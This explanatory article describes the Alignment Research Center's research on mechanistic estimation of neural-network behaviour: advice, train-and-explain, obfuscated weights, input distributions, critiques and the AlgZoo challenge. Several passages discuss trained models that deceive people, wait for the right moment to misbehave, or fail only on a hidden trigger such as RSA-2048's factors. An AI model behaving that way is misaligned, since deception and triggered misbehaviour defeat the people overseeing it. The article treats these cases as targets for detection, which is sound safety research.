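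One possible cause is that different gates share inputs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true with probability 1/8, but treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. The advice can include the fact that they share a variable, and the estimator can then correct its calculation without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the circuit's output may depend on only the first 10 of its 100 input bits. Those bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit outputs 1 on 502 of them. Fair coin flips would give 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so 502 needs no explanation beyond chance. The advice identifies the 10 relevant bits, and the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings to get the exact average.

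If there is time for only m cases, the estimator can check those and assume that half of the others return 1. Averaged over random functions of ten bits, its mean squared error is

(1024 − m)/(4·1024²),

compared with about 1/(4m) for sampling. At m = 512, these are 1/8192 and 1/2048. Sampling does best by comparison at this budget, where its error is only four times as large. In such cases even a good mechanistic estimator gains no more than a constant factor, which is why the principle asks it only to match sampling.

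Neyman and colleagues hope that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The principle does not imply this, since it guarantees nothing better than sampling for any network.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

Sampling itself meets the conditions on time and expected error, so the principle would be trivial without the requirement that G be mechanistic. So far, the only statement of that requirement is an informal rule against assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

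Neyman and colleagues apply the rule to an estimator that runs a network on 100 inputs. Suppose the advice supports only an initial estimate of zero, and the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ (about 0.0001 for n = 20), because the runs establish the outputs on only those 100 inputs and give no reason to change the estimate of zero for the others.

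If the network always returns 1, that estimate is almost as wrong as possible. The principle then implies that some short advice explains why the network always returns 1, and the estimator may return 1 only if it is given such advice.

The rule allows randomness. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a function λ that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and its values at 1,000 random numbers add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, treats the values at different numbers as unrelated, and divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here.

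That estimate assumes, without proof, that the values are unrelated. Winer holds that if they were related, some heuristic argument would explain why, and the estimator could use that argument as advice.

The rule also applies to everything inside the network. An estimator may not infer from 100 samples that two hidden units are correlated, even if it calculated the distribution of those samples from the weights. Otherwise it could evade the rule by sampling an intermediate quantity instead of the output.

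The rule doesn't specify which starting assumptions are allowed. Suppose an estimator assumes that the network returns 1 with the same unknown probability on every input, and that all values of this probability are equally likely. After 100 ones in 100 runs, Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 101/102, close to the sampling estimate of 1. Each step follows from the assumption, but the assumption implies that the tested inputs are representative of the others. A formal definition would have to exclude this assumption but allow the one that the values of λ are unrelated.

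Neyman and colleagues reply that they agree well enough about which methods count as mechanistic for the principle to guide research. That may be true within one group, but nobody can prove or refute the principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

### Train and explain

The principle promises only that good advice exists. A more useful version, which Neyman and colleagues call "train and explain", also requires that someone can find it. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), with

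Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The bound on the error now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

If finding the advice takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst weights and E can choose the most helpful advice.

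In average-case terms, E receives the coin flips of the sampler that produced the network, while the solvers in Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem receive only the finished instance. Estimation could therefore be hard from the finished weights alone but easy with access to the training process.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Estimating a network with random initial weights is the base case, and a rule for updating the advice after each step of gradient descent would be the inductive step. So far ARC has only ideas for what that rule might be.

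The estimator does not have to check the advice. Suppose T draws many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. E can observe this and report that the network's average output is unusually high for a random draw, but it has no short proof of this.

In the original version of the principle, verifiable advice would require about |θ| times as much computing time. To see why, suppose every θ gives an unrelated random function of n bits, and someone chooses the θ whose average is furthest from 1/2. Among 2^|θ| functions, the largest squared distance is about |θ|/2ⁿ, so guessing 1/2 is as accurate as sampling with up to about 2ⁿ/|θ| runs. To match more runs than that, the estimator can check all 2ⁿ inputs, and the extra factor of |θ| gives it just enough time. For a network with a trillion weights, this factor would make the method unusable.

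*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), by the Center's executive director, splits the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, to which he gives less than even odds. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

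The evidence for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics, where people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. It is uncertain whether the same holds for the patterns gradient descent finds, because they are far more complicated than the ones people find.

### Obfuscated weights

Program obfuscation could also hide a neural network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. Suppose someone takes a program that always returns 1, obfuscates it, and encodes it as a neural network. A few runs would suggest that the network's average output is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to rely on runs, and it might find nothing in the weights that explains the output. It would then do much worse than sampling.

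As with obfuscated circuits, good advice still exists, such as the original program and the obfuscator's coin flips, but it may be infeasible to find from the weights alone.

ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. In the example, E has the seed and can read the program before T obfuscates it. Winer extends the argument to everything a model learns. He thinks extracting all of a finished model's knowledge is probably infeasible, but an observer could collect it piece by piece during training.

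This answer works only for those who control the training from the start. Someone who downloads finished weights has neither the seed nor a record of the training. The same applies to a developer who continues training someone else's network.

### Trained weights as typical draws

One proposal for finding advice is to look for a distribution under which the trained weights are typical. Finding one would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. For example, a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns might be the product of a 1,000-by-10 matrix and a 10-by-1,000 matrix. Such a matrix is extremely rare among matrices with independent random entries, but it may be typical of products of two random factors. The advice would list the factors' 20,000 entries, and the estimator would use a method designed for random products of this kind.

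Neyman and colleagues describe a general version based on compression. A program θ is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it in time O(|θ|) and then run it. They propose to find an estimator that works without advice on every program that is not efficiently compressible. For a program that is efficiently compressible, the advice would be its shortest efficient compression, and the estimator would analyse that instead. They hope any structure that misleads an average-case estimator also makes the program compressible.

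Winer suggests that the compression may need several levels. AlphaZero, a game-playing network, learned entirely by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed can therefore reproduce all its weights, but only by repeating the training. More useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

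One-way functions are a problem for this proposal. Suppose a network applies a one-way function f to part of its weights, w, and uses the result y = f(w) to control the rest of its computation. The string y might be structured, for example because it encodes a simple program, while w looks random and has no efficient compression. An estimator that treated w as a random string would treat y as random too, and would give a wrong estimate of the network's behaviour.

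ARC acknowledges that, for this reason, the proposal does not quite work as stated, and suggests compressing the output of the one-way function instead of the weights. This is easy in the example because the estimator can compute y from w, and the advice can then describe the structure of y. But a network may compute many intermediate quantities, and a general method would have to determine which to compress.

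### Inputs without a known distribution

The principle assumes uniformly random inputs, but people's prompts to a language model follow a distribution that nobody can write down. One way around this is to use a generative model to turn random bits into realistic inputs, and to treat the generator and the network as one larger network. But the generator must learn from real data, so the estimator would have to account for what the generator has learned.

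ARC now proposes to learn the input distribution from samples and to analyse only the network mechanistically. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. We have 1,000 samples and want to estimate the probability that an input exceeds 3, which is 0.135%. Estimating the mean from the samples and then calculating the probability from the Gaussian formula gives a mean squared error almost 70 times smaller than using the fraction of samples above 3. This gain depends on the Gaussian assumption, and if the true distribution had a heavier tail, we might not detect it from 1,000 samples.

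Winer treats the data and the network differently because training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them. Nothing has optimized natural data in this way, unless someone has deliberately poisoned it.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the greatest obstacle to the plan is how to handle facts about the data. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear that way in the training data, and that nothing in the network explains it further. An explanation must take such facts as given. But if it could also take "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a fact about the data, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

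A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that no sharp line is necessary, because the method will favor simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher also reported that ARC no longer accepts any purely computational fact without explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to calculate from a chess program's weights how much less often it wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing as many games as the same computing budget allows.

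Matolcsi also worried that a search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might use up its budget deriving the theory of gravity and never reach the part of the network that plans a deception.

According to the 2026 reply, ARC no longer needs to decide what deserves an explanation. It now wants one piece of advice, about as large as the network, that helps the estimator with typical questions about the network. The estimator works out unimportant details when a question requires them, and takes longer when more accuracy is needed. This goal is clearer but more ambitious, because the advice must capture all the structure that training put into the network.

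In a separate post on low probabilities, Matolcsi describes a model that fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three with probability of about 8·10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is about 2·10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so no analysis of the weights is guaranteed to find it.

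ARC's answer was that an estimator needs to capture only the correlations that the model itself has learned. A model that waits for the right moment to misbehave must have some way to recognize that moment, so such an estimator might be enough to catch deliberate deception. It would not give accurate rates for accidental failures. Matolcsi adds that he never understood exactly what it means for an estimator to capture as much as the model has learned.

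He also discusses a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Developers who do not know the factors can only include guesses in their test distribution, and each guess is astronomically unlikely to be correct. Even an accurate estimate of the failure rate would then be too small to influence training. Neyman and colleagues want to allow test distributions that nobody can sample from efficiently, such as one in which every input contains the correct factors. A mechanistic estimator would not need samples, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for making this work.

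### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first attempt at trained weights concerned a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights W and trained second-layer weights v. The network takes a Gaussian input x, computes a weighted sum f(x) of the hidden units, and applies an activation function to f(x). In the principle's notation, θ is v and c is W, so the estimator must work for every v and most W.

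The mean of f(x) is easy to calculate, but the mean of the final output depends on the whole distribution of f(x). Cumulant propagation can fail here because some choices of v make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones. For example, a wide enough hidden layer can approximate the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ of four inputs. This product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but its fourth cumulant is 78 and its sixth is 49,440.

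Neyman and colleagues instead expand f in Hermite polynomials. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d form a table with n₀^d entries, and every cumulant of f(x) is an infinite sum of products of these tables. The tables can serve as advice. With 100 inputs and ten million hidden units, for instance, the degree-3 table has a million entries, which is much smaller than v. They believe an algorithm could learn the tables while gradient descent trains v.

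The remaining difficulty in 2025 was evaluating the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force fits within the time limit. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs a fast way to identify negligible terms. Even a complete solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer and first-layer weights that stay random.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing whether anyone can explain a trained network completely. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a list of Gaussian random numbers and return the position of the second largest. An explanation counts as successful if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy at least as good as sampling with the same amount of computation.

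| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far better than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For two numbers x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network decides by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in two thin wedges next to the line x₀ = x₁. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, and together they contain about one input in 13,000. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

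ARC also measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. For this network, checking the signs and sizes of the parameters contributes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions contributes 4 bits, and the two near-equalities contribute 11 bits each, for a total of 40. Training plausibly applied about that much selection to the weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood. The method would fail on deeper networks because the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with depth.

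In the 432-parameter network, ARC has worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. Some keep track of the largest number so far, and others of the largest number when one particular entry is left out. These values help identify the second-largest number, which is the smallest of the maxima found by leaving out each entry in turn. For the list 3, 7, 5, those maxima are 7, 5 and 7, so the second-largest number is 5. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units, and ARC has not managed to match most of the trained network's units to them.

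Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and the descriptions of the first five are only approximate. ARC has not found a way to combine these partial descriptions into an estimate of the accuracy. Sampling is hard to improve on for such a small network because one run takes about 2,900 multiplications. A computer can do 10,000 runs in well under a second and estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

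ARC has published the network as an open challenge. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so entrants should test their methods on many versions of it, made by adding noise to the weights or retraining from different seeds. ARC would regard a method that matches sampling as a major breakthrough. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
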